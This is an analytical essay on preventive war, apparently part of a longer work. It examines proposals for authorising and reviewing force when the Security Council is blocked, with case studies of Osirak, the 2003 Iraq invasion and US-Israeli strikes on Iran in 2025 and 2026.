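Banta argues that even if everyone joined and every claim proved true, the scheme would still permit disastrous wars, because it pays too little attention to what happens after them. Many writers on just war now consider justice after war when judging whether a war is proportionate. A demanding version of this view requires an attacker to expect a more stable and more just peace than the one it broke. Banta thinks anyone committed to universal human rights should accept this version. Preventive wars have difficulty meeting the requirement, because removing a threat often means removing the government behind it.

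Banta tests the scheme on an imaginary version of the Iraq war in which Iraq does have weapons of mass destruction and ties to terrorists, and much of the world accepts the evidence. The Council is still deadlocked, so the United States leads a coalition of reasonably democratic states, and hardly anyone suspects its motives. It promises beforehand to abide by an impartial review, which then finds in its favour. Banta asks whether the occupation would have gone any better.

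Banta thinks not, because Iraqis would have experienced the same invasion. Polls taken in the first year showed that most were glad to be rid of Saddam Hussein but distrusted American intentions, and Banta doubts that a better procedure at the United Nations would have changed their minds. He quotes Luban, who asks why people under attack should believe an invader who says it only wants to remove a threat.

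The scheme also would not have supplied enough soldiers. Research on nation-building suggests that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents. Iraq had about 25,175,000 people, so the coalition needed roughly 503,500 soldiers, but the United States never had as many as 200,000 there. Banta argues that if the United States had announced a force of half a million, Iraqis and others would have suspected a war of conquest. But a smaller force could not stop the looting that wrecked ministries and factories in the first weeks and drove people towards sectarian militias.

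The American administrator, Paul Bremer, then made matters worse by purging thousands of members of the old ruling party from their jobs and disbanding the army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work. A commission that examined the case for war would not have prevented either decision. Banta cites an estimate of half a million Iraqi deaths, most due to the war's aftermath. On his reading, the scheme lets an attacker whose claims prove true keep control of the occupation, so its limits on occupiers would have applied only if Iraq turned out not to have the weapons.

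This is a serious criticism, because most of the scheme's incentives concern whether a government tells the truth before a war, and a government can be truthful about a threat while having no idea how to run the country it invades. But Banta's test is a little harsh. *The Preventive Use of Force* would also hold attackers accountable for the proportionality of their actions, and a commission could count a bungled occupation under that heading. The commission would have to report again some years later, when the consequences were known, and part of the money would have to stay in escrow until then. An attacker that stood to lose $50 billion if order collapsed would have had a reason to read the State Department's long study of the likely problems, which Banta says key officials neglected in favour of books about Germany and Japan after 1945.

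Banta goes further and claims that even the worst result of leaving Iraq alone would probably have been better than the war. In his worst case, terrorists use Iraqi weapons to kill large numbers of Americans, and the United States then invades in self-defence, with better prospects for the peace. This claim is much less convincing. The comparison depends on how many people the terrorists kill, and he gives no figure. An attack with nerve gas might kill thousands, but a nuclear bomb in a large city could kill as many people as the war did. The later invasion would also face the same looters, militias and shortage of soldiers.

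His argument applies mainly to invasions. The five governments that bomb the anthrax plant without invading don't have to govern the country afterwards. But the host's government stays in power, still has its scientists, and may want a weapon more than before, to deter another raid. It could take years to rebuild the plant somewhere else, so a single review held soon after the strike would miss the rebuilding.

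## Who could authorise force when the Security Council is blocked

Suppose the five governments have signed their contract and shown the Security Council their evidence about the anthrax plant. Eleven of the fifteen members vote for the strike, but a permanent member vetoes it. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the five could then take their case to a coalition of democracies. Three other possible substitutes for the Council are the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote; a regional organisation, such as the African Union; and an agreement in which the host state consented to intervention before the crisis began.

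### Whether the Council has the only say

All four substitutes face the objection that states gave the Council the power to decide and it has decided. Buchanan and Keohane answer this objection in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), which covers force used to stop humanitarian disasters and to protect elected governments from violent overthrow, but not preventive force. They accept that the Council is normatively legitimate but deny that its legitimacy is exclusive, which would mean that nobody else may act in its area without its permission.

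They judge international institutions by their "Complex Standard", which has three substantive criteria, about what an institution does, and three epistemic criteria, about the information it provides and its ability to learn. An institution need not fully satisfy every criterion, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more substantive criteria it satisfies and the better it satisfies them. It also need not be just, because states disagree about what justice requires and would make little progress towards it if they withheld support from every flawed institution.

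| Criterion | What it asks of an institution | How the Council does, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability (substantive) | It does not persist in serious violations of basic human rights | Generally meets it, despite some abuses by UN troops |
| Institutional integrity (substantive) | Its conduct roughly matches its declared goals and procedures | Mixed: it failed to stop mass killing in Rwanda, Bosnia and Darfur |
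| Comparative benefit (substantive) | It does more good than states could achieve without it | Meets it, mainly through peacekeeping |
| Reliable information (epistemic) | It gives states what they need to coordinate | No separate verdict |
| Transparency (epistemic) | Those who hold it to account can see what it does | Poor: members negotiate in secret and pay little for a bad veto |
| Capacity for revision (epistemic) | It can change its goals and rules through reasoned argument | Better: it now does more for human rights, but the veto looks permanent |

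Buchanan and Keohane conclude that the Council is legitimate but badly flawed. Their verdict depends heavily on comparative benefit, for which the evidence is thin. They do not give the Council much credit for the decline in large wars after 1945, because nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could also explain it. They rely instead on two studies, one co-written by Michael Doyle, which found that peacekeeping works. But peacekeepers usually arrive after a ceasefire and with the consent of the parties, so their success is only weak evidence that the Council makes good decisions about war.

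The argument against exclusive legitimacy has four premises:

1. The Council has sometimes failed to authorise justified interventions against genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, and there is no sign that it has changed.
2. It has little prospect of improving much, because it lacks systematic procedures for accountability and its permanent members will not give up the veto.
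3. If an institution repeatedly fails in one of the main functions that justify it, obstructs others who would perform that function, and is unlikely to improve much, then others may try to create a better one, provided that they have a reasonable chance of success and the risk of bad side effects is acceptably low.
4. At least one alternative to the Council meets those two conditions.

They conclude that the Council does not have exclusive legitimacy over humanitarian intervention, and that states may try to develop a superior alternative.

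The Council's failures are well documented. Its inaction in Rwanda in 1994 contributed to between 500,000 and 800,000 deaths. It authorised force to protect civilians in Libya in March 2011, but from that October Russia and China vetoed a series of much milder resolutions on Syria. Pessimism about reform has also proved justified. In 2009 the UN Secretary-General asked permanent members not to veto action against mass atrocities, with the support of 35 states, and France and Mexico launched a similar appeal in 2015, but the veto remains. The premise that a better alternative is feasible is much less certain, because the Council's failures do not show that anyone else would do better.

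The argument is weaker still when applied to preventive force. Everyone could see what had happened in Rwanda, but if the Council wrongly refuses to authorise a preventive strike, the mistake comes to light only if the feared attack takes place. In the best-known case where the Council withheld approval, Iraq in 2003, it now looks to have been right. Even if the argument succeeds, it only permits states to try to build a better institution, and the five governments still may not bomb the plant before one exists.

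The substitutes differ in who decides and in what, if anything, makes the decision lawful:

| Substitute | Who decides | Legal basis | Checks | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Two thirds of the states voting | A 1950 resolution that allows recommendations | Public debate among all UN members | The resolution does not mention force against a mere threat |
| Regional organisation | Its members | Its own treaty, subject to Article 53 of the UN Charter | Neighbours share the costs and risks | Needs the Council's authorisation; one member may dominate |
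| Democratic coalition | A supermajority of democracies, in the Princeton version | None in the Charter | The Council considers the case first; some versions add later review | Excluded powers see it as hostile |
| Precommitment regime | The states named as guarantors | The host's consent, given in advance | The host can revoke; nine Council members can annul | A government planning to break the terms can revoke first |

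### The General Assembly

In the autumn of 1950, Soviet vetoes were keeping the Security Council from taking further action over the war in Korea. The United States and six other countries proposed a way round them, which the UN General Assembly adopted by 52 votes to 5. Under the resolution, *Uniting for peace* (1950), if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from doing its job, the Assembly takes up the matter immediately and can recommend collective measures. A majority of UN members can call an emergency session, and so could any seven members of the Council, which then had eleven seats. The session may begin within twenty-four hours of the request.

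The five could therefore get a hearing very soon after the veto. General Assembly recommendations on peace and security need two thirds of the members voting, or 129 states if all 193 vote. Such a majority would include many governments with no stake in the dispute, so it would do more than any other substitute for Security Council authorisation to persuade the world that the five had a right to act.

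But the resolution does not quite extend to preventive force. It allows the Assembly to recommend collective measures against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it mentions armed force only for a breach or aggression. A plant that has not yet released any anthrax is at most a threat. A lawyer for the five could point out that the resolution does not expressly exclude force in such a case. Still, its drafters named all three situations in the same sentence and mentioned force for only two, so the omission was probably deliberate.

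Even against an aggressor, the Assembly can only recommend force. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that only the Council can require coercive action. This limit matters less when one state has attacked another, because Article 51 already allows other states to help the victim. The recommendation then only adds political support. The anthrax plant's host has not attacked anyone, so the recommendation alone would have to make the strike lawful, and it is doubtful that a recommendation can do that. The Assembly has never had to test this. It came closest to authorising a war in February 1951, when it called on states to keep assisting the UN operation in Korea, which the Council had already recommended.

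A lesser-known part of the resolution might help the five more. It set up a Peace Observation Commission of fourteen states, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Iraq and Israel, to report on areas where international tension endangered peace. If the Council was not dealing with a dispute, the Assembly could send the commission by a two-thirds vote, with the consent of the country it would visit. A similar body could inspect the anthrax plant before anyone bombed it. The host could refuse, but that would make other governments more suspicious.

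The Assembly can also invite a permanent member to explain its veto. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) requires the Assembly to debate the situation within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The state that cast the veto may speak first. The resolution also invites the Council to send a special report on the veto at least seventy-two hours before the debate. The Assembly adopted the rule two months after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine and, according to the United Nations, did so without a vote.

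This partly achieves what Buchanan and Keohane wanted, since it presses opponents of force, as well as supporters, to justify their positions. Speaking for the three Baltic states in a later debate, Lithuania's representative called it a remarkable step towards accountability. But nobody checks whether the vetoing state's reasons are true, the state faces no penalty if they are false, and the Assembly cannot override the veto. According to the United Nations record, the presiding officer of the same debate urged delegations not to let it become "just a pro forma event".

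### Regional organisations

NATO's war over Kosovo is the usual model for regional authorisation. Daalder thinks regional organisations are an attractive alternative because the states that decide are often the ones that will bear the burdens of a war and enjoy its benefits. If every country in a region, including those downwind of a strike, believes that a plant makes anthrax, their agreement is better evidence than the word of five distant governments.

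Regional organisations can also be a front for a powerful member. Daalder's examples are the eastern Caribbean states that endorsed the American-led invasion of Grenada in 1983, Russia's role in the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet republics) and, to a lesser extent, Nigeria's role in the West African bloc ECOWAS. Much of Asia has no suitable organisation. A global danger also threatens every region, so neighbouring states have no special claim to decide on it.

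Article 53 of the UN Charter, which bars regional enforcement without the Security Council's authorisation, is a further obstacle. The African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, seems to conflict with this rule. Article 4(h) of the Act lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity if its assembly of leaders so decides, and does not mention the Security Council. Defenders of the Act can argue that members consented to such interventions when they joined, so the interventions are not enforcement in the Charter's sense. If that argument fails, the Charter prevails over the Act under Article 103 of the Charter.

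The argument from consent works only against an organisation's own members. This distinguishes the African Union's rule from the Kosovo model, since Serbia had never joined NATO or agreed that it might intervene. If the anthrax plant's host belongs to the same regional body as the five, and that body's treaty covers germ weapons, the five can argue that the host consented. They could not rely on the African Union's Article 4(h), because it covers only three kinds of atrocity, and a weapons plant is not among them, however many people its weapons might kill.

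African leaders have also been reluctant to use the power. In December 2015 the African Union's Peace and Security Council decided to send 5,000 troops to Burundi, where political violence was growing, and threatened to seek intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused them. Burundi refused, and the leaders dropped the plan at their summit the following month. The heads of neighbouring governments may understand a crisis better than anyone, but they also know that the power could later be used against their own countries.

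The Security Council could reconcile regional action with the Charter by approving it afterwards. The Princeton Project on National Security, a large study of American strategy that published its final report in 2006, suggested rules for authorising force retroactively when a crisis demanded immediate action or political stalemate had blocked the Council. This might work in an emergency that left the Council no time to vote, but it would not help after a veto, because the member that vetoed the action could also veto its later approval.

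The project therefore also proposed abolishing the veto on resolutions authorising action in a crisis and replacing it with a supermajority of perhaps three quarters in an enlarged Council, which would be 18 votes in a Council of 24. But amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so any one of them can block this change.

### A coalition of democracies

Supporters of a democratic coalition want it to be able to authorise force without waiting for the Security Council's permanent members to give up their vetoes. The coalition's members would be constitutional democracies, meaning states with free elections, entrenched civil rights and independent courts. *The Preventive Use of Force* included such a coalition as a fallback in 2004, and others soon proposed their own versions.

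Daalder and Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive War, A Useful Tool*, propose that states seek authorisation first from the Security Council, then from a regional organisation, then from a coalition of like-minded states, possibly democracies. They designed this sequence for preventive force against terrorists, weapons programmes, genocide and the spread of deadly diseases. In their view, sovereignty is conditional. States have a responsibility to head off dangers to others that develop inside their borders, and if they fail, outsiders may have to step in.

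John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who directed the Princeton Project, worked out a "Concert of Democracies" in more detail. To join, a state would have to hold regular free elections, guarantee civil and political rights that independent courts could enforce, and promise not to use force against other members. It would also have to accept that outsiders may act if it fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Members would include India, Brazil, South Africa and Mexico as well as America's existing allies. If reform of the Security Council proved impossible by the end of the decade, the members could further agree to authorise force themselves when a veto blocked the Council. They would still have to try the UN first, but a supermajority could then approve the operation, and no member would have a veto.

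Buchanan and Keohane did not think this provided enough accountability. The version they considered most plausible concerns humanitarian intervention. The coalition would have to warn the Council before acting, so that the Council could reconsider. The coalition could act only against massive violations of the most basic rights, such as genocide. It would also have to justify its action in advance and have it reviewed afterwards, much as in the 2004 scheme.

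The case for trusting democracies is partly that their citizens and institutions are more committed to human rights, and partly that a free press, organised opponents and elections expose their governments' bad arguments. Daalder adds that legitimacy does not depend on how many states support an action. He estimates that no more than a third of UN members are true democracies, but doubts that support from a larger number of authoritarian governments would make an action more legitimate.

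Whether this is persuasive depends on the kind of decision. If the facts are public, as they often are in a massacre, a government's commitment to human rights may matter most. But the decision about the anthrax plant would rest largely on secret intelligence, which a free press cannot easily check. In 2002 and 2003, American and British newspapers were legally free to question claims about Iraq's weapons, but many repeated them.

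The coalition might still have done better over Iraq than any single democracy did. France, Germany, Canada, India, Brazil, South Africa and Mexico all declined to support the invasion, so a supermajority looks unlikely. Daalder and Steinberg thought a government that cannot convince most of its democratic peers should take that as a reason to pause. Ikenberry and Slaughter (2008), in *Democracies must work in concert*, argued that opposition from friendly democracies would have influenced American public opinion more than opposition in the Security Council did. They wrote partly to distinguish their plan from Senator John McCain's proposed League of Democracies. They said the world most needed to renew its existing institutions, and that the Concert was a way to press for this.

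That may be true, but a check works only if the powerful state respects it. The Bush administration already knew what the French and German governments thought. Opposition within a formal coalition might have lost it more votes at home, or the administration might have invaded anyway, as it did without the Council's approval.

### Why Buchanan and Keohane turned against it

Democratic leaders answer to their own voters, and the people they bomb cannot vote them out. Leaders may therefore underestimate how much an intervention will harm foreigners, including those it is supposed to help. They may also pursue their own strategic interests while sincerely believing that they are acting for humanity. Buchanan and Keohane thought democracy was an inadequate safeguard for these reasons, so they added advance justification and later review to provide accountability that elections do not. An independent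 body with access to the bombed country could at least record the foreign deaths.

Their other objection was that much of the world would not accept the coalition, however carefully it made decisions. It would exclude China and Russia and claim a right to act where they had used their vetoes, so both would probably regard it as a military alliance against them. The members' promise not to use force against one another makes this worse, because democracies would be authorising force against other kinds of government while exempting themselves.

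One of the two men was present when Americans discussed the Princeton Project's report with Chinese participants in Shanghai and Beijing. A note in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* describes the Chinese criticism of the idea as vociferous and sustained. The Chinese participants apparently did not object to all use of force. At the Brookings workshops that Daalder describes, Chinese participants indicated that Beijing would probably have supported limited air strikes on Iraq in 2003, on the scale of the four-day American and British bombing campaign of 1998. They may have objected mainly to losing control of the decision.

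Buchanan and Keohane expected this hostility to do practical harm. States that rejected the coalition would close their airspace to its aircraft and press their allies to do the same. Nationalists in the excluded countries would grow stronger, and their governments might form new alliances. Democracies and autocracies would find it harder to cooperate on trade, financial stability and climate change. Buchanan and Keohane concluded that the coalition's decisions would not be enough better than the Council's to justify these risks.

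In *Liberal Hierarchy and the Licence to Use Force* (2005), the international relations scholar Christian Reus-Smit made the more basic objection that proposals of this kind would create a legal hierarchy of states, with liberal democracies holding special rights to use force. Better intelligence or stricter review would not remove this inequality. His objection is close to Vinx's, that the ban on preventive war protects a society of equal states, but it focuses more directly on which states would be exempt from the ban.

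A coalition of democracies would claim authority over states that had never agreed to it, including some that fought for independence from governments that would now be judging them. Its defenders could reply that the UN Charter already creates a cruder hierarchy, because five states have permanent seats and vetoes as a result of who won the Second World War, whereas any state could in principle qualify for the coalition by becoming a democracy. But UN members accepted the veto when they ratified the Charter. The coalition would need similar consent from the states it judged to escape the charge of creating a hierarchy, and if it could get that, it would hardly need to limit its membership to democracies.

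One proposal, in an essay published by the Carnegie Council, is to soften the division by admitting decent non-democracies as associate members, with a right to be consulted but no vote on most issues. This might satisfy some smaller states, but it offers little to China or Russia, which would be giving up a veto for a right to be consulted.

By 2011, Buchanan and Keohane no longer supported the body that, under their 2004 scheme, would take over when the Council failed. They were discussing humanitarian intervention, but their reasons apply at least as strongly to preventive war. A hostile government has more reason to fear a coalition that may attack it for what it might do than one that responds to a massacre. The scheme's review and penalties could still operate within the Council, but the five would again have no lawful or widely accepted way around a veto.

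### The precommitment regime

Buchanan and Keohane proposed instead that the country where force might be needed should choose in advance who may intervene. In a precommitment regime, an elected government would sign a contract authorising a group of democratic states, the guarantors, to intervene on its territory if specified events occurred. The guarantors would not need the Council's approval, so no permanent member could block them with a veto.

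The main trigger is violence that the elected government cannot control, either because it is too weak or because someone has driven it from power. If this leads to massive human rights violations and the Council does nothing, the guarantors may intervene. The contract can also cover less extreme cases, such as a military coup. It cannot cover an elected government that gradually becomes authoritarian, because outsiders would find it too hard to decide when that had happened. A government also may not use the contract to suppress a popular movement.

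A new democracy that does not yet control its army might want such a contract to deter a coup. A country that has recently escaped dictatorship or ethnic war might want one to guard against a relapse. A government that expects a neighbour to invade on a humanitarian pretext could at least use one to choose who intervened instead. Buchanan and Keohane thought the idea would be most useful in Africa, where they counted 67 constitutional changes of leadership between 1960 and 2005. Depending on the count, between 21 and 31 per cent of these led to an attempted coup within four years.

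A legitimate government could revoke the contract at any time, but officers who had just seized power could not. The contract would have to require justification in advance and review afterwards. The parties would report it to the Security Council and register it with the UN. The Council could annul it at any time by a procedural vote of nine members, which no member could veto. Grounds for annulment would include a danger to international peace, or the protected government rigging elections or silencing its opponents. The Council could also act itself before the guarantors did.

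This reverses the usual effect of a deadlock, because the guarantors may act unless nine members object beforehand. If seven members want to annul the contract and eight do not, it remains in force.

The annulment rule has the same weakness as the scheme's procedural vote on penalties, because a permanent member can insist that a question is not procedural. A permanent member that was also a guarantor could do this to keep its contract with a client that had stopped holding elections. Buchanan and Keohane worry that a regime could become an oppressive alliance, and annulment is their main protection against that.

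Guarantors may also fail to intervene. Their voters may have changed their minds by the time a coup happens, or their governments may want good relations with the new rulers. ECOWAS threatened to use force after soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president in July 2023, but never sent troops. Buchanan and Keohane hope that clear triggers would make it more embarrassing for guarantors to break their promise, though they concede that embarrassment may not be enough.

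### Can a state consent in advance to force against itself?

Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids force against another state. Foreign troops who help a government put down a mutiny at its request are not using force against that state, and lawyers widely accept that such an invitation can make their presence lawful. If the government promised years earlier to admit the troops, that raises little difficulty as long as it still agrees when they arrive, but the case is hard if whoever is in power by then refuses.

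Some lawyers hold that no treaty can license force in that case. The prohibition on aggressive force is a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by agreement, and Article 103 of the UN Charter is a separate obstacle. Supporters of advance consent reply that a consenting state is not setting the prohibition aside, because force it has agreed to was never prohibited. This reply works only if consent remains valid after a government withdraws it. If it does not, the guarantors can claim that the host breached the treaty, but a breach does not usually entitle them to use force.

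Buchanan and Keohane try to avoid the problem by treating the people as the party to the contract, with the elected government signing as their agent. If soldiers then overthrow that government, an intervention targets the regime that took power from the people, not the people who consented. This makes moral sense, but many of the people may support the coup, and international law mostly deals with states through their governments and has no settled way to establish whether a people still consents.

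Buchanan and Keohane also compare the contracts to defensive alliances such as NATO, which rest on the right of collective self-defence in Article 51. The comparison is weak because that right applies when there is an armed attack, and a country's own army seizing the presidential palace is not normally an armed attack on the country. The contracts would have to rest on consent instead. Buchanan and Keohane say they are not specialists in international law and leave the right legal form to lawyers.

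Cyprus shows what can go wrong. When it became independent in 1960, it signed a treaty that made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of its independence and constitution. If they could not agree on a joint response to a breach, each reserved the right to act alone, but only to restore the arrangements the treaty had created. In July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president, and five days later Turkey landed troops, citing the treaty. The coup soon collapsed, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain.

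Lawyers still argue about whether "action" in that treaty included force. Even if it did, the treaty provided no procedure for deciding when the guarantors had achieved their purpose. Under a precommitment regime with independent review, the reviewers could have reported that the coup was over and that the Turkish army was staying for other reasons, though they could not have made it leave.

Adapting the idea to prevention would require a different trigger. The anthrax plant's host would have agreed years earlier that others could destroy any germ weapons plant they found on its soil, and an AI treaty might include a similar clause. Revocation then becomes a much bigger problem. After a coup, the government that signed usually wants the guarantors to intervene, but that government may itself be running a secret weapons programme. If it can revoke its consent at will, it will do so before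 it builds. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Making consent irrevocable for, say, twenty years would prevent this, but a later government that opposed the contract would then face foreign bombers under its predecessor's promise.

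## How states justify force and who checks them

Suppose the five governments bomb the anthrax plant without a mandate, a coalition's approval or a contract with the host. If they claim self-defence, they still have to report to the Security Council under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is the only duty to explain a use of force that binds every state. In practice, governments that attack to remove a distant threat have mostly met it by sending a letter, and have faced little further questioning from outside their own country.

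### The report under Article 51

As Buchanan and Keohane complained, a state reports on itself and faces no penalty for a false report. The Charter also does not define "immediately" or specify what the report must contain. A state that sends no report takes a small legal risk, because the International Court of Justice remarked in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a missing report may suggest that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence.

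Governments make full use of their freedom to decide whether, when and how to report self-defence to the UN Security Council. Sievers and Daws (2019), in *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure, describe an American letter that arrived two weeks after a drone was shot down near the Strait of Hormuz. Turkey reported operations in Syria and Iraq with no end date. Israel's outgoing chief of staff said in January 2019 that his forces had hit Iranian targets or Iran's allies "thousands" of times, although Israel had apparently not reported any self-defence action to the Council since 2006. India bombed a camp in Pakistan that February and called it a "non-military pre-emptive action", avoiding the language of self-defence.

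Brazil has asked for reports detailed enough for others to judge whether the force was necessary and proportionate. Mexico's representative said he did not know whether the Council did anything with the letters "beyond acting as a filing office". Sievers and Daws found no Council practice of reviewing the letters, and thought it nearly impossible for the Council to agree on one now.

*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a Harvard study of how states react to claims about the use of force, found that most claims draw no public response from other governments. The accompanying catalogue, described in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), contains more than 400 letters sent to the UN between 1945 and 2018. One reason for the silence is that the UN does not routinely tell its members when a letter arrives.

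The silence matters because customary law can change when a state claims a new right and others accept it. Scholars who treat silence as acceptance usually do so to support a wider right to use force. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, but Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) denies that this muted response helped make such strikes legal. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, so before then it had made no legal claim for other states to accept.

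*State silence in international law* (Azaria, 2026), a talk to European governments' legal advisers, sets out when silence can count as acceptance. The attacker must have made a clear and consistent legal claim, and the silent state must have known about it, had reason to object and had time to do so. Azaria thinks a state outside the Security Council can be presumed to know of an Article 51 letter only once the UN has published it in its official record of Council practice. If a government gives several incompatible reasons for an attack, nobody can tell which one other states accepted, so the law stays as it was. Vague letters therefore do little to weaken the law, but they give a later reviewer very little to check.

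### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and that destroying it was self-defence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the site, had found no breach of Iraq's obligations.

In Resolution 487, the Council condemned the raid, declared that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. The United States voted in favour. In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, quotes the American view that there was no evidence Iraq was planning an attack, and that a state's military capacity alone does not justify using force against it. Jeane Kirkpatrick,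 the American ambassador, gave the Council a narrower reason, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

Israel paid Iraq no compensation. The United States held up deliveries of fighter aircraft for about two months, and the IAEA suspended its technical assistance to Israel. The Security Council did not impose sanctions, which an American veto would have blocked.

Historians still disagree about whether the raid on Osirak slowed Iraq's nuclear programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Israel's defenders argue that if Osirak had been running, Saddam Hussein might have had a plutonium bomb by the time he invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who worked from Iraqi sources, concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, especially with French technicians and inspectors watching.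 She also concluded that the raid persuaded Saddam to fund a serious weapons programme in secret.

This complicates any scheme of later review. A commission reporting in 1982 would have had a clean inspection record and some hostile speeches as evidence. One reporting in 1992 would have found a weapons programme, which seems to vindicate Israel, but the raid may have helped to cause that programme. Reviewers would have to ask what the target was doing on the day of the strike, because its later conduct may be a reaction to the strike.

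### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq has received more scrutiny than any other preventive war. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, spent over a year looking for weapons of mass destruction. Its first leader, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that autumn that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had hoped to start again once sanctions ended, but the group found no formal plan to do so.

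That settled whether the main claims were true but left it to national inquiries to judge whether making them had been reasonable. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler reported in July 2004 that the government's published dossier had gone to the "outer limits" of the intelligence and left out warnings about how thin it was. The committee found no deliberate distortion and blamed no individual. The American commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. President Bush had set up the commission, and its mandate did not cover how politicians had used the intelligence.

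In 2008 a Senate committee compared officials' speeches with the intelligence they had at the time. Many of the statements about weapons matched what the agencies believed, although officials often left out the agencies' disagreements. The intelligence did not support the statements suggesting a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

Britain's second major inquiry into the Iraq war, under Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 after seven years. It found that the war had not been a last resort and that Tony Blair's government had described the threat with unjustified certainty, but it declined to say whether the war was legal. A Dutch inquiry under the judge Willibrord Davids had addressed that question in 2010, finding that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law, though the Netherlands had given the war only political support.

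These inquiries come close to the later review that Buchanan and Keohane wanted, at least on facts and reasonableness. They went further in one respect, because British and American investigators read secret files that their governments would be very unlikely to have shown to a foreign commission. But the governments chose the questions, and the answers often came too late to matter. American voters re-elected Bush a month after Duelfer reported, and British voters re-elected Blair in 2005. Blair had been out of office for nine years when Chilcot published his findings.

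The United States and Britain faced no international penalty for invading Iraq. In May 2003, before the Iraq Survey Group had begun work, the Security Council recognised them as occupying powers in Resolution 1483 and let them spend Iraq's oil revenue for the country's benefit, under international audit. Buchanan and Keohane would have sharply limited an attacker's control over the country if its claims did not prove true. Resolution 1483 also kept 5 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue going to victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The United States and Britain did not have to compensate Iraqis for the 2003 invasion.

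The United States lost about 4,500 soldiers in the Iraq War, most of them during the occupation. Insurgents would have fought the occupation even if Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, so these losses were not a penalty for falsely claiming that it did.

### Iran, June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Five days later, in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, the US Mission to the United Nations told the Security Council that the United States had acted in collective self-defence, meaning in defence of Israel. But the stated objective was preventive: to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium and stop it from "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". The Mission cited Iran's missile attacks on Israel in 2024 and earlier attacks on American forces by militias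 that Iran supported, but it did not identify an imminent attack.

Some of the claims had a solid basis. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, a legal defence of the later war, quotes a New York Times report that Iran held about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That level of enrichment is far higher than power stations need and close to weapons grade. The claim about intent was weaker. Three months before the strikes, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that American agencies did not think Iran was building a weapon.

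After the strikes, Iran expelled the inspectors, and the head of the IAEA said he could no longer be sure where the uranium was. The attackers had damaged the facilities but had also indirectly lost the best independent source of information about the uranium.

The Security Council met but adopted nothing on the strikes. UN sanctions on Iran returned that September after Britain, France and Germany, despite Russian and Chinese objections, invoked a procedure attached to the 2015 nuclear deal.

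### Iran since February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. In *The Best Available Self-Defense*, Khachatryan counts nearly nine hundred strikes in the first twelve hours, which killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of its senior command. Iran fired at Israel, at American bases in the Gulf and at civilian sites in neighbouring states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz.

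President Trump reported to Congress first. In that report, dated 2 March, the White House (2026) called the Iranian threat "untenable" and gave several purposes for the strikes, including protecting American forces, keeping shipping moving through Hormuz and defending allies. The Security Council had to wait until 10 March. Michael Waltz, the American ambassador, signed the letter and addressed it to the Council's president, who that month was Michael Waltz. (Qatar was writing to him in the same capacity about Iranian attacks on its territory, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar Sends Ninth Identical Letter to UN, UNSC Regarding Iranian Aggression* (2026).)

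In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, Waltz called the operation the "latest stage" of the armed conflict he said was already under way in June 2025. He argued that any judgment of how imminent the threat was had to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979, and said Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. He named no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel between the June 2025 ceasefire and 28 February.

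The full legal argument appeared on 21 April, when Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, published the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Iran's attacks on Israel and on American forces, directly and through militias, gave both countries a right of self-defence and began an armed conflict.
2. A conflict ends only when the fighting stops with some stability and permanence. The ceasefire of June 2025 was a pause for talks, and all sides went on preparing to fight.
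3. While a conflict continues, a state defending itself does not have to show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.
4. If it did have to show necessity and proportionality again, the scale of the Iranian threat would satisfy both tests.

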